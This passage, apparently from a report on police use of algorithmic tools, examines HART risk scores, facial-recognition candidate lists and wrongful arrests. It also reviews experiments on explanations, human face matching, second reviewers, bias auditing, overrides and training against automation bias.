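According to Fair Trials, Durham used HART to make more than 22,000 assessments of about 12,200 people. Thompson reports that the force stopped using it in September 2020, while Fair Trials and Kent and colleagues give 2021. Durham said that keeping the model updated and meeting the ethical and legal requirements took too many resources.

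The model needed updating. On the data used to build it, HART identified 73 per cent of the people who went on to have a serious offence recorded, but in the 2013 test it identified only 53 per cent. Models usually do worse on new data, but crime records were also changing. Sexual offences rose sharply as a share of recorded crime after 2013, perhaps partly because more victims came forward.

Newer data would have created a different problem. If a man rated as moderate risk joined Checkpoint and stopped offending because of it, HART would appear from the records to have overestimated his risk. Kent and colleagues warn that retraining a model on such records can make it less accurate.

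### A face search gives no reasons

A face-recognition network gives an operator even less explanation for its results. During training, the software adjusts its calculations until two pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce different ones. The numbers in a template do not correspond to the width of a nose or the shape of an ear, so nobody can truthfully tell the operator that the software matched two men because of their noses.

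A developer could colour the parts of the image that most affected the score. If this map highlighted a hat, the operator would have a good reason to distrust the score. But if it highlighted the eyes, she would learn very little, since the software probably uses the eyes for wrong matches too.

She can still know what the tool measures, which pictures it compares and what it leaves out.

More importantly, she can check the result by comparing the photographs, even without knowing how the software produced it. HART's custody officers could understand every predictor on the list but could not check a forecast until two years had passed.

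The operator needs to keep her own reasons separate from the software's. Suppose she notices that both men have a scar above the left eye. The scar is evidence for the match, but she doesn't know whether it affected the score. If she writes that "the software matched the scar", the investigator may think that she and the software each found it independently.

### What experiments on explanations found

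*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on whether explanations help people notice when a tool has gone wrong. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model. Some saw only the model's estimates, while others also saw how it calculated them, including how much each bathroom added to the price.

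People who could see how a two-input model estimated apartment prices were better at predicting its estimates, so they had understood it, but they did not make better use of its good advice. When the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, they were worse at correcting the mistake than people who could not see the calculation. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them and may have kept them from noticing how strange the apartment was.

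*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested people on tasks where they and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school entrance test. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

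Explanations can give people unearned confidence in a tool, because a fluent, plausible explanation may be no more common or convincing when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Explanations raised retired police officers' trust in a predictive policing tool without improving their decisions, but did not significantly change the Dutch officers' trust.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found a case in which explanations helped. In five studies, 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In some conditions, the AI's answer came with a line showing the route. Checking whether the line crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a difficult maze, and people who had the line were less likely to accept wrong answers.

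In easy mazes, the line made little difference, because people could check the answer without it. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for a correct one. These results suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the gain, and that an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

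*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations from the AI made no significant difference. This is consistent with the maze studies, because the average includes many explanations that give people nothing to check.

### Which explanations would help an officer

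The maze results suggest testing any explanation in police software by whether it helps the officer find a mistake faster than she could without it. A summary of a case file passes if each sentence links to its source page, because she can open the page and check what the witness said. A number-plate alert passes if it shows the photograph of the plate.

The usual explanation of a risk score doesn't help an officer judge whether the forecast is right. Suppose a tool rates a man as high risk "because of 12 previous offences and a first arrest at 14". The officer can confirm both facts, but she still doesn't know whether he will attack someone. If confirming them makes her more confident in the forecast, that confidence is misplaced, because she has checked only the inputs.

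A more useful note would point the officer to the forecast's weaknesses. It might include a reminder to look up offences outside the force area, which the score leaves out, and show how close the trees' vote was. One person in Urwin's study would have been rated low risk with 198 votes, against 196 for moderate risk and 115 for high risk. Another had 454 votes for low risk. An officer who saw only "low risk" would have treated the two forecasts as equally firm. Both people were later arrested for serious offences, so even a clear vote is no guarantee, but a second look is most likely to be worth the officer's time when the vote is close.

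### How much an operator should have to understand

The evidence does not support making every operator learn how a tool calculates its scores. According to Oswald and colleagues, HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points, which nobody could review during a custody shift. Even seeing a calculation with only two inputs, which people did understand, made them worse at catching a large mistake.

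Someone still has to examine the calculation. Kent and colleagues want at least the people who choose and oversee the tool to have access to its source code. Oswald and colleagues suggest that a force should have access to a data scientist who can explain and justify the tool, much as a forensic pathologist explains a post-mortem. These specialists can look for a badly chosen outcome or a biased predictor across thousands of cases, which an officer dealing with one suspect cannot do.

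The operator should know exactly what outcome the tool predicts, over what period and area, what information it has already used, what it lacks, and which kind of error its makers designed it to make more often. For HART, this would fit on one page. A force could test an officer's understanding by giving her a forecast and several facts about the suspect, and asking which facts would justify a different rating. A robbery in Leeds might, because HART uses only Durham's records, but a long record in Durham would not, because HART has already taken it into account.

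None of the experiments on explanations tested this kind of knowledge, so it may not improve officers' decisions. The argument for requiring it is that without it, an officer cannot tell whether she disagrees with the tool because of new information or because of something the tool has already counted.

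## Checking a single result for error or bias

An officer who reviews a single result can catch only some mistakes. By comparing two clear photographs, she may see that one man has a mole and the other does not. But she can't tell from one result whether the tool treats one group of people worse than another, and the photographs won't help her if an innocent man looks exactly like the suspect.

Spotting a wrong face sounds like the easy part of the job, but most people are bad at it.

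### Matching strangers' faces

Noyes and Moreton (2021), in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*, told a parliamentary committee that people easily recognise someone they know but find it hard to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports that people get up to 20 per cent of comparisons wrong, even with good photographs taken in similar light and from a similar angle. Professionals can do just as badly. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) asked Australian passport officers to compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else.

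Checking a candidate list is harder still, because the software has searched a whole database for the people who look most like the suspect. White, Dunn and colleagues tested this task with real passport photographs in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Each participant saw one photograph and eight faces that the software had picked from more than a million. Half the lists included an older photograph of the same person. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the right face or say that it wasn't there.

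| Group | People tested | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who review candidate lists | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers checked about 60 such lists a day and had worked in the passport office for eight years on average, yet they did no better than people who had never done the job, and longer-serving officers did no better than newer ones. Scores among the passport office's staff, including the examiners, ranged from 20 to 85 per cent.

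The time limit doesn't explain the poor scores. In an earlier experiment without one, students still got only 45 per cent right with adult faces, and fewer with children and teenagers. The gap between photographs probably explains some of the errors, since the two pictures of each adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But participants also did badly when the right person was not on the list, which White and colleagues attribute to how well the software finds lookalikes. If they are right, better software could make the operator's job harder, because the wrong faces on her list would look even more like the right one.

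The reviewer's own ethnicity may matter too. Noyes and Moreton point out that people are usually worse at comparing faces of an ethnicity other than their own. In the passport experiment, however, participants did slightly better with non-white faces, perhaps because the database contained fewer of them and so fewer close lookalikes. A police force therefore has to test its operators to learn which faces they find hardest.

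### What a training course changes

An officer can learn a great deal about error without getting better at spotting it in a result. For example, she might be able to explain how a camera held close to a face distorts the nose, and still judge that photos of two different men show the same person.

Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed 11 courses for police, passport and border staff and tested four of them. Fewer than half of the 11 mentioned that comparing faces is difficult. Two of the courses tested, both one hour long and online, made no difference to accuracy. A half-day course for 204 staff of an Australian government agency also made no difference, although 93 per cent of them thought they had improved. A course like this may do harm, because an officer who wrongly believes she has become good at comparing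 faces has less reason to ask for a second opinion.

The fourth course lasted three days and taught staff of a British police service to compare faces feature by feature, as forensic examiners do. The 32 trainees improved on an easy test with studio photographs. On a test that resembled their real work, with a good photograph beside a poor one, they scored 72 per cent after the course, compared with 71 per cent for a group of students who had taken only training known to be ineffective. The researchers suggest that the poor images may not have contained enough detail for the method to work. If so, it would be useful to teach operators when to reject an image, which they can learn without getting better at matching faces.

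A narrower course has done better. Examiners rely heavily on ears and on marks such as scars, moles and freckles, which novices tend to undervalue. Teaching novices to compare these features raised their accuracy by 6 per cent, almost half of the examiners' advantage, according to *Masked face identification is improved by diagnostic feature training*. Practice also needs feedback. The passport officers had plenty of practice, but presumably seldom found out which of their decisions were wrong. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, recommends training on varied pictures of the same person, so that trainees learn how much one face can change.

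### Forensic examiners and super-recognisers

Two groups compare faces much better than most people. Forensic facial examiners do it for a living, with long training and guidance from senior colleagues. Super-recognisers have an exceptional natural ability that appears to be largely inherited.

Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, gave super-recognisers and forensic examiners an international test for examiners, made up of 20 difficult pairs of photographs. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect judgement scores 100, the examiners averaged 91 and the super-recognisers 88. Novices, most of whom were Metropolitan Police officers with no professional experience of the task, averaged 76.

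The examiners took 8.7 hours over the test, or about 26 minutes a pair, while the super-recognisers took just over an hour. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person, an error the examiners never made. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9 per cent of the time and super-recognisers almost never. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident end of the scale.

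Towler and colleagues (2023) suggest having super-recognisers search candidate lists and examiners check the matches they select. This would suit police work, where a quick search finds the leads and a wrong lead can get an innocent person detained. It might also require fewer examiners than expected. UK law enforcement requests 300,000 searches each year. One 26-minute comparison for each would take 130,000 hours, roughly the work of 80 full-time examiners. Most searches would need no comparison, because the operator would reject the whole list.

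It isn't clear how much of the examiners' skill comes from training, since some may have chosen the job because they were already good at it. Either way, a force can test applicants on realistic candidate lists and choose the best, which White and colleagues recommend as a cheap way to improve accuracy.

### How to check a face

Before opening the candidate list, the operator should study the still and write down what she can see, such as the shape of an ear or a scar on the chin, and what the picture is too poor to show. If she sees a candidate with a scar first, she may persuade herself that a smudge in the still is also a scar.

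When an officer reviews a list of possible face matches, the screen should hide names, criminal records, scores and, if possible, ranks until she has made up her mind. Another verdict, whether from a computer or a colleague, can change how alike two faces look to her. Judging by Dror and Wertheim's study of fingerprint examiners, hiding the ranks matters more than hiding the scores. With a risk tool, a custody officer can write down his own estimate before he sees the score. If the two differ, he has a reason to find out what information the tool used that he didn't, or the reverse.

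The reviewer should then look for differences. The software chose every face on the list because it resembles the suspect, so another similarity adds little. A single difference can rule out a match if age, lighting, expression and the camera can't explain it. For example, an earlobe that is attached in one picture and hangs free in the other would rule out a match if both pictures are sharp enough to show it.

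Experiments only partly support this advice. In *Feature instructions improve face-matching accuracy*, people rated the similarity of 11 facial features before giving their answer. They got better at recognising pairs that showed the same person but no better at rejecting pairs that didn't, and police most need the second skill. Forensic examiners in the passport experiment missed the right face as often as everyone else but chose a wrong one much less often. Telling ordinary operators to look for differences may not be enough to make them as good as examiners at finding them.

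The form she fills in must therefore let her answer "inconclusive" or send the pictures to a specialist. If she can only choose between "match" and "no match", a doubtful case will sometimes reach the investigator as a match.

Finally, she records her reasons, including which features she compared, which she couldn't see and what she knew about the candidate when she decided. Writing them down may expose a weak one. The investigator can also see from the record which evidence the operator has already counted, so that nobody counts it again. If the case goes wrong, someone can use the record to find out where.

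An operator who follows all these steps can still misjudge one face in several, so the investigator needs a different kind of evidence before she acts.

### What remains without the match

*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, proposes that investigators imagine deleting the name suggested by the face match from the case file, then ask what reliable evidence would still connect that person to the offence. If none would, they have a lead to follow but no grounds for an arrest.

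Evidence can look independent of the software's result when it isn't. Suppose a witness described a slim man in his twenties with curly hair, and the software finds a man who fits that description. The description adds little support to the match, because the software searched for people who resemble the man in the still, and anyone it found was likely to fit the description, guilty or not. A detail that the still doesn't show, such as a forearm tattoo or a Glaswegian accent, would be much stronger evidence.

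A line-up has the same weakness. If facial recognition software has picked out an innocent lookalike, a witness may well choose him from the line-up because he resembles the man she saw. A court settlement therefore bars Detroit police from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a software match and a line-up.

Evidence can count even if the police would never have found it without the tool, as long as it would still mean something if the match were wrong. Suppose the match leads an investigator to check a man's online sales, and she finds him selling a bicycle with the stolen one's serial number. The serial number would still connect him to the theft if she deleted the match from the file.

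When live facial recognition matches a passer-by to someone wanted on a warrant, the police already have grounds to arrest the wanted person. The officer only has to establish that the passer-by is that person, for example from a document or fingerprints.

The test also works on text. Suppose an officer planning for a football match asks an AI assistant about the visiting supporters, and its answer mentions disorder at an earlier game. The officer should set the answer aside and look for that game in the fixture list and in the records of the force that would have policed it. If it appears in neither, the assistant has probably invented it. Asking the assistant whether it is sure would not verify the answer.

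### Two arrests and the checks that would have prevented them

When officers finally showed Alvi Choudhury a picture of the Milton Keynes burglar, he asked whether it looked anything like him. They laughed at how little it did, according to his account in Wilding. He told Liberty Investigates that the man in the footage was noticeably younger and had different features, apart from similar curly hair.

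If that is right, a competent comparison before the arrest would have spared him ten hours in a cell. If Thames Valley Police officers did make a comparison, they presumably knew that the software had chosen him, and nobody has suggested that they had any special skill with faces. Mike Neville, a former detective who trains the force's super-recognisers (people unusually good at recognising faces), told the New Statesman that the force has about 40 of them and consulted none.

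The removal test would have helped as well. Without the match, the facts Wilding reports point away from Choudhury, who was at work at the time of the burglary and had never been to Milton Keynes. Officers could have invited him to an interview and checked his account before deciding whether to arrest him. His lawyers are pursuing a claim against the force for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

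A more careful comparison of the photographs would not have prevented a wrongful arrest in Jacksonville, Florida, because they showed someone other than the suspect. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* recounts the case from a local news report. A sex offender, Richard Steven Cook, used a dating app to contact an undercover officer he believed was a 13-year-old girl. He sent two photographs copied from another man's Facebook page. Police ran them through a face search and got the name of the man pictured, a 38-year-old assistant supermarket manager. They arrested him. After he was released on bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them a baby.

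The software had found the right face, but the police had assumed that whoever appeared in the photographs had also sent them. Even an expert forensic examiner would only have strengthened their belief that they had the right man. They needed to ask who controlled the account. The company behind the app might have had a phone number, an email address or a record of where the user logged in, and any of these could have shown that the account was not his. Apart from the match, nothing in the published description of the case connected him to the messages.

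### A second reviewer who knows the first one's answer

A police force worried about mistakes like these may add a second reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers decide separately.

Suppose two reviewers check each match, and each of them, working alone, would pass 30 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But if the second reviewer sees that the first has approved a match, she may pass 80 per cent of the false matches that reach her. Then 0.3 × 0.8, or 24 per cent, get through, which is not much lower than the 30 per cent that one reviewer would pass.

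Hiding the first answer does not make the two reviewers fully independent, because the two will tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Suppose half the false matches are easy to spot and each reviewer passes 10 per cent of them, while the other half are close lookalikes and each reviewer passes 50 per cent. Each reviewer then passes 30 per cent overall. If their errors are otherwise independent, both reviewers will pass 1 per cent of the easy ones and 25 per cent of the lookalikes, which averages 13 per cent. The figure would be 9 per cent if all the false matches were equally hard to spot.

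| Review of 1,000 false matches | Number that get through |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 300 |
| Two, the second knowing the first's answer | 240 |
| Two working separately, fooled by the same lookalikes | 130 |
| Two working separately, with unrelated mistakes | 90 |

These figures are invented, but experiments suggest that separate judgements are worth having. Towler and colleagues (2023) found that averaging the answers of two or three experts working alone was more accurate than relying on individual experts. Adding the software's scores usually improved accuracy further. People and software seem to judge likeness differently. Among the test's pairs of different people, the ones that looked least alike to humans tended to look most alike to the software. This suggests that some of the software's mistakes will be obvious to a person, although the test had only seven such pairs. Skitka's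 pairs of students gained nothing from working together, but they had sat at the same screen with the same aid.

An investigator can't act as the independent second reviewer in a face search, even if nobody tells her what the operator thought. She receives only the results he passed, so she already knows his answer. An independent review needs another operator who receives a mix of faces the first operator passed and faces he rejected, without knowing which are which.

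Requiring a second reviewer's approval also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20 per cent of correct matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 64 per cent of the correct ones. That may be acceptable in a shoplifting case. In the search for a kidnapper, police might prefer to follow up any match that either reviewer approves, and require stronger evidence before they arrest anyone.

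### Why one result cannot show that a tool is unfair

Thames Valley Police conceded that Choudhury's case might be an example of a biased tool, but nobody could establish this by looking at his photograph, because software that treated every group equally would still sometimes confuse two South Asian men. Bias is a plausible explanation only because the National Physical Laboratory had run thousands of searches and found many more false positives for Asian people than for white people.

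An operator's own experience is too small a sample to show whether a tool is biased. Suppose a tool returns a wrong face in 2 per cent of searches for white people and 4 per cent of searches for Black people. An operator who has run 50 searches for each group can expect one mistake for white people and two for Black people. About two times in five, she will by chance see at least as many mistakes for white people as for Black people, and she might reasonably conclude that the tool is fair. After 5,000 searches for each group, a force could expect about 100 mistakes for white people and 200 for Black people, which would be a clear difference.

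To count errors, the police force must log every search, including unsuccessful ones, and record the demographic group of the person sought, what the tool returned, what the reviewer decided and whether the result later proved right. It needs the unsuccessful searches to calculate an error rate, and the reviewers' decisions to tell whether an unfair outcome came from the tool or from the people who checked it.

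Waiting for victims to come forward is a poor substitute for checking results. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), Choudhury's solicitor recalls that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners had said there was "no evidence of adverse impact in any individual case", and that this was "more by luck than design". He writes that the luck ran out with Choudhury. But Choudhury learned about the software only after he complained, and other innocent people may never ask about it.

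Adensamer and Klausner (2021), in *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, distinguish between the "retail bias" of one official and the "wholesale bias" of a tool. In their example, a caseworker who handles 12 cases a day has an irrational preference for people with asymmetrical eyebrows. He affects 3,000 people in a year of 250 working days. If a tool with the same bias guides 300 caseworkers in 30 offices, it can affect 900,000 people a year, and none of them can avoid it by going to another office.

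A biased tool can also be harder to notice than a biased officer. An officer who treats people unfairly may stand out from her colleagues, whereas officers who all use the same biased tool will have similar results and no reason to question them. But a tool is easier to test than an officer, because a laboratory can run thousands of photographs through it and repeat the test after an update.

### When overrides help and when they do harm

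Officers who know that a tool is biased may want to correct it case by case, but this can make the bias worse. After Kentucky gave judges risk scores for bail decisions, the gap between Black and white defendants' jailing rates grew. Judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties were more likely to follow the tool. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) cite this finding in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, but their own study shows officials overriding a tool to good effect.

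Researchers studied call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gave each report a score from 1 to 20. The county later discovered that the tool sometimes received wrong information, such as a zero where a family's records showed previous contact with the authorities, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. The researchers worked out what the scores should have been and looked at what the workers had done.

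The workers had often compensated for the mistake without knowing about it. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher, and about 30 per cent of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, since more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range.

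Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate such a case. Workers overrode the label more often when it was a mistake, but they still investigated 57 per cent of those cases, compared with 66 per cent of all cases with the label. What the caller had said may have justified some of these investigations.

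De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could open the same records the tool had misread and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study was retrospective, not an experiment, so it can't prove this. But it would explain why these overrides helped, while the practitioners in the study cited by Kent and colleagues made a risk tool less accurate by changing its scores. The Allegheny workers had information that the tool should have received but hadn't.

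The researchers also found no sign that workers' readiness to follow the tool differed between Black and white families. Kentucky and Allegheny had opposite results with the same kind of safeguard, so a police force has good reason to log its officers' overrides by group and check them regularly.

Allegheny's good result may not last. A call worker who joined after 2016 has never had to judge a family's records without a score beside them, and might not notice when the score doesn't fit the records. Police forces will face the same problem when officers who learned to assess suspects and victims unaided retire. Their replacements will need to practise on cases with the score hidden so that they can form their own opinion to compare with it.

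## Whether training reduces over-reliance

Teaching people that a tool can be wrong is easy, but changing what they do when it is wrong is much harder. Students in Skitka's study knew that their flight aid made mistakes, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Researchers have tried warnings, practice with a failing aid, and lessons about a specific tool, mostly on students and online volunteers. Police officers have taken part in a large trial of decision training, but the trial involved no software.

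Advice to train officers goes beyond this evidence. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios, 2026) recommends training that makes officers aware of bias and prepares them to question AI outputs. The recommendation draws on unpublished research into how English police use AI, and the article reports no test of such training.

### Warnings and orders to check

Skitka compared three kinds of instruction in her flight experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told one group only that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told another that they must. The third group also had to check, but Skitka first explained that people tend to rely too much on such aids. She described omission and commission errors and how to avoid each.

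Students who knew that they could check the instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those who had to check followed 3.31, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who had to check and had also learned about the errors followed 2.59. Explaining the errors therefore seems to have had an effect that the order to check did not have alone, though Skitka never tested the explanation without the order. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction, which made no difference.

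A reduction of a third is worthwhile when it takes only a short talk, but the students who heard the talk still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions.

The talk also didn't reduce omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and none of the three kinds of instruction changed this. This is probably because wrong advice from the aid at least gives students a cue to check the gauges. When the aid misses an event, they have no cue, so they have to watch the gauges constantly. Similarly, a safeguarding officer can learn to question every "high risk" score she sees, but she may never see the file of a victim whose score is wrongly low. To catch that mistake, she needs a routine, such as reading some of the low-scoring files every week.

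Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 2000. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is fair if they mean that training cannot eliminate the bias, but the students who heard the talk made fewer commission errors.

Whether police officers would benefit as much is uncertain. The students flew straight after the talk, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered it a month later. Skitka also counted only errors of over-reliance. A student who ignored the aid entirely would have made none of these errors, but would have lost its help on the events where it was right.

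### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Trainees can also experience a tool's failures instead of just hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded. The students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve blocked or a sensor broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and proposed a repair. The students could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs.

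The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use it, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter made sure they noticed. For the others, it worked perfectly throughout.

All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. Later it missed another, and at the end it gave a wrong diagnosis.

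| | Warned only | Warned, and saw the aid miss faults in training |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the earlier missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the later missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about three-quarters | about three-quarters |

The training had a large effect on how students handled the earlier of the two faults the aid missed. By the later one, the students who had only been warned had caught up, because the aid had by then really failed them. They learned about as much from a real failure as the others had from staged ones. The case for staging failures is that people's first lesson then harms no one. If an officer's first lesson is a real false match, an innocent person may spend the night in a cell.

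The training did not help the students with the wrong diagnosis. They had learned that the aid might fail to raise an alarm, and they looked at the instruments more often while no alarm was showing, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the others did. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful between alarms.

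People seem to learn to watch for the particular kind of failure they have seen. An officer who practises on false alerts from live facial recognition may get better at doubting alerts but still miss a wanted man whom the system fails to flag. A course for face-search operators would therefore need candidate lists without the right person, lists with the right person near the bottom, and a search in which the software has matched a bystander.

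Better checking doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to recognize that it was wrong.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey examined this gap with 88 engineering students and a similar simulation. All the students had passed a test of finding faults unaided, and the researchers warned them to check every diagnosis. For half of them, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the working session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail.

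This is the best evidence that experience of failure can stop people from following bad advice, though 11 mistakes are too few to estimate the size of the effect. The failure also came at the start of the job rather than in a course, and people may discount what happens in a classroom because they expect tricks there.

Six of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had not finished checking. The other five had opened every reading they needed. Four of these seemed to have taken in little of what they saw, and the fifth could report that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but followed the aid anyway. A police force that audited only whether officers opened the photographs would not detect either problem.

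In the groups that worked for two hours, students who saw the aid fail at the start trusted it less afterwards, and their trust never rose to the level of the others'. They also checked slightly more, opening 97 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 per cent for the others. But two hours is a short time. Most London officers could work for years after a course without seeing another false alert, and would probably need to practise again.

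Staged failures can also lead officers to think a tool is less accurate than it is. If 3 of the 10 alerts in a course are false, an officer may expect the same rate on duty and let a wanted man go because she assumes a correct alert is false. The trainer has to tell her the real rate and explain why the course uses a different one.

### Lessons about a particular tool

It would be more efficient to teach people where a tool tends to fail, so that they know which results to doubt. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried a version of this with online participants who had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some first worked through a tutorial built from a model's patterns, with examples of the words that had given fake reviews away. They did better afterwards, both with and without the model's help. This shows that people can learn a task from a model's patterns, but those who do may also miss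 the cases that the model misses.

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) taught people about an AI system's mistakes, using practice examples chosen to show where the system was reliable and where it was not. Participants answered questions with the system's help, and those who drew the right lessons from the examples did better. In a later study, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) used software to find groups of cases where people should rely on an AI system more or less than they did, and to describe each group in a plain sentence. Teaching people about these groups could make them more accurate.

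The police can already base such a lesson on the National Physical Laboratory's error rates for different groups. An operator could practise on matches for Black women and for white women, with feedback after each, and learn how much more to doubt the matches for Black women. But the lesson will go out of date when the Home Office replaces the software, and operators will then have to unlearn what they learned about its weaknesses.

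General lessons about AI last longer but are less help in judging a particular result. Chiang and Yin (2022) gave laypeople short lessons on how machine-learning models can perform worse on data unlike their training data, and found that this could make people rely less on a model in such unfamiliar cases. An officer can use this lesson only if she can recognise an unfamiliar case. For example, she needs to know that the developers tested the tool on sharp photographs to recognise that her blurred still is different.

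General knowledge about AI may not be enough to reduce over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* found that it made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice.

### Professional experience and the West Point comparison

A police force might hope that experience on the job can replace a training course. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

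| Radiologists | Usual accuracy | Accuracy when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate in normal conditions, so their ordinary accuracy did not predict how differently they would cope with bad advice. Years of practice helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the advice was bad. They also had an advantage over most police officers, because they specialize in reading this kind of image.

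The comparison of West Point cadets with the public seems more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, 236 cadets and 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from three features, such as the shape of the tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. On the easier tasks, cadets switched to the AI system's wrong answer 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

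The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they said it was still being tested (4.6 per cent). The description made practically no difference among the public.

This is how a police force would like its officers to behave, and West Point does teach its cadets about AI. But the study cannot show that the teaching made the difference, as the researchers accept, because nobody assigned people at random to West Point. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. They also took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, and chatbots became common in between. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and a few other differences, but not for temperament or a habit of taking tests seriously.

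To find out, West Point could test a new class, give the AI course to half the cadets immediately and to the rest a year later, and test everyone again before the second group starts. A police force that compared its trained officers with untrained ones would have the same problem as the West Point study, because the keenest officers tend to volunteer for courses.

The study also reports that cadets and the public were equally prone to algorithm aversion, at 44 and 45 per cent. These figures are hard to believe. The cadets' figure represents 229 of their 516 easy trials with AI advice, but the advice was right in only about half of those trials, so cadets would have had to reject nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. The count apparently includes everyone who kept their answer, even if they kept it because the advice agreed with them. Whether the cadets' caution led them to reject good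 advice therefore remains unknown.

### A police course that changed decisions

The best evidence that a course can change how officers make decisions comes from Chicago. According to J-PAL's *A Cognitive Training to Improve Police Decision-Making* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 1,059 officers to a course called Situational Decision-making, or Sit-D, and 1,011 to a comparison group that took a mix of the force's other courses. Sit-D consisted of four four-hour sessions over several weeks. Officers learned to notice their own stress and common errors such as assuming the worst, and to think of more than one explanation for what they were seeing. They practised in a simulator with life-size figures on a screen, then reviewed each scene with a trainer to find where they had jumped to a conclusion.

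Four months later, the officers watched a video of a driver jumping out of his car during a police stop and listed as many explanations as they could. Sit-D officers gave more varied explanations and more often suggested that he might need help. When they judged from a photograph whether someone was committing a crime, they were quicker and remembered more of the details that counted against their own answer.

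The course also changed how officers behaved at work. Those who had taken Sit-D used non-lethal force 29 times a month per 1,000 officers, compared with 38 times in the comparison group. They made 28 discretionary arrests, for offences such as disorderly conduct, compared with 37. The evidence is stronger for arrests than for force. If the course had no effect on force, a difference this large would still occur by chance between 5 and 10 per cent of the time, which many researchers would not accept as proof.

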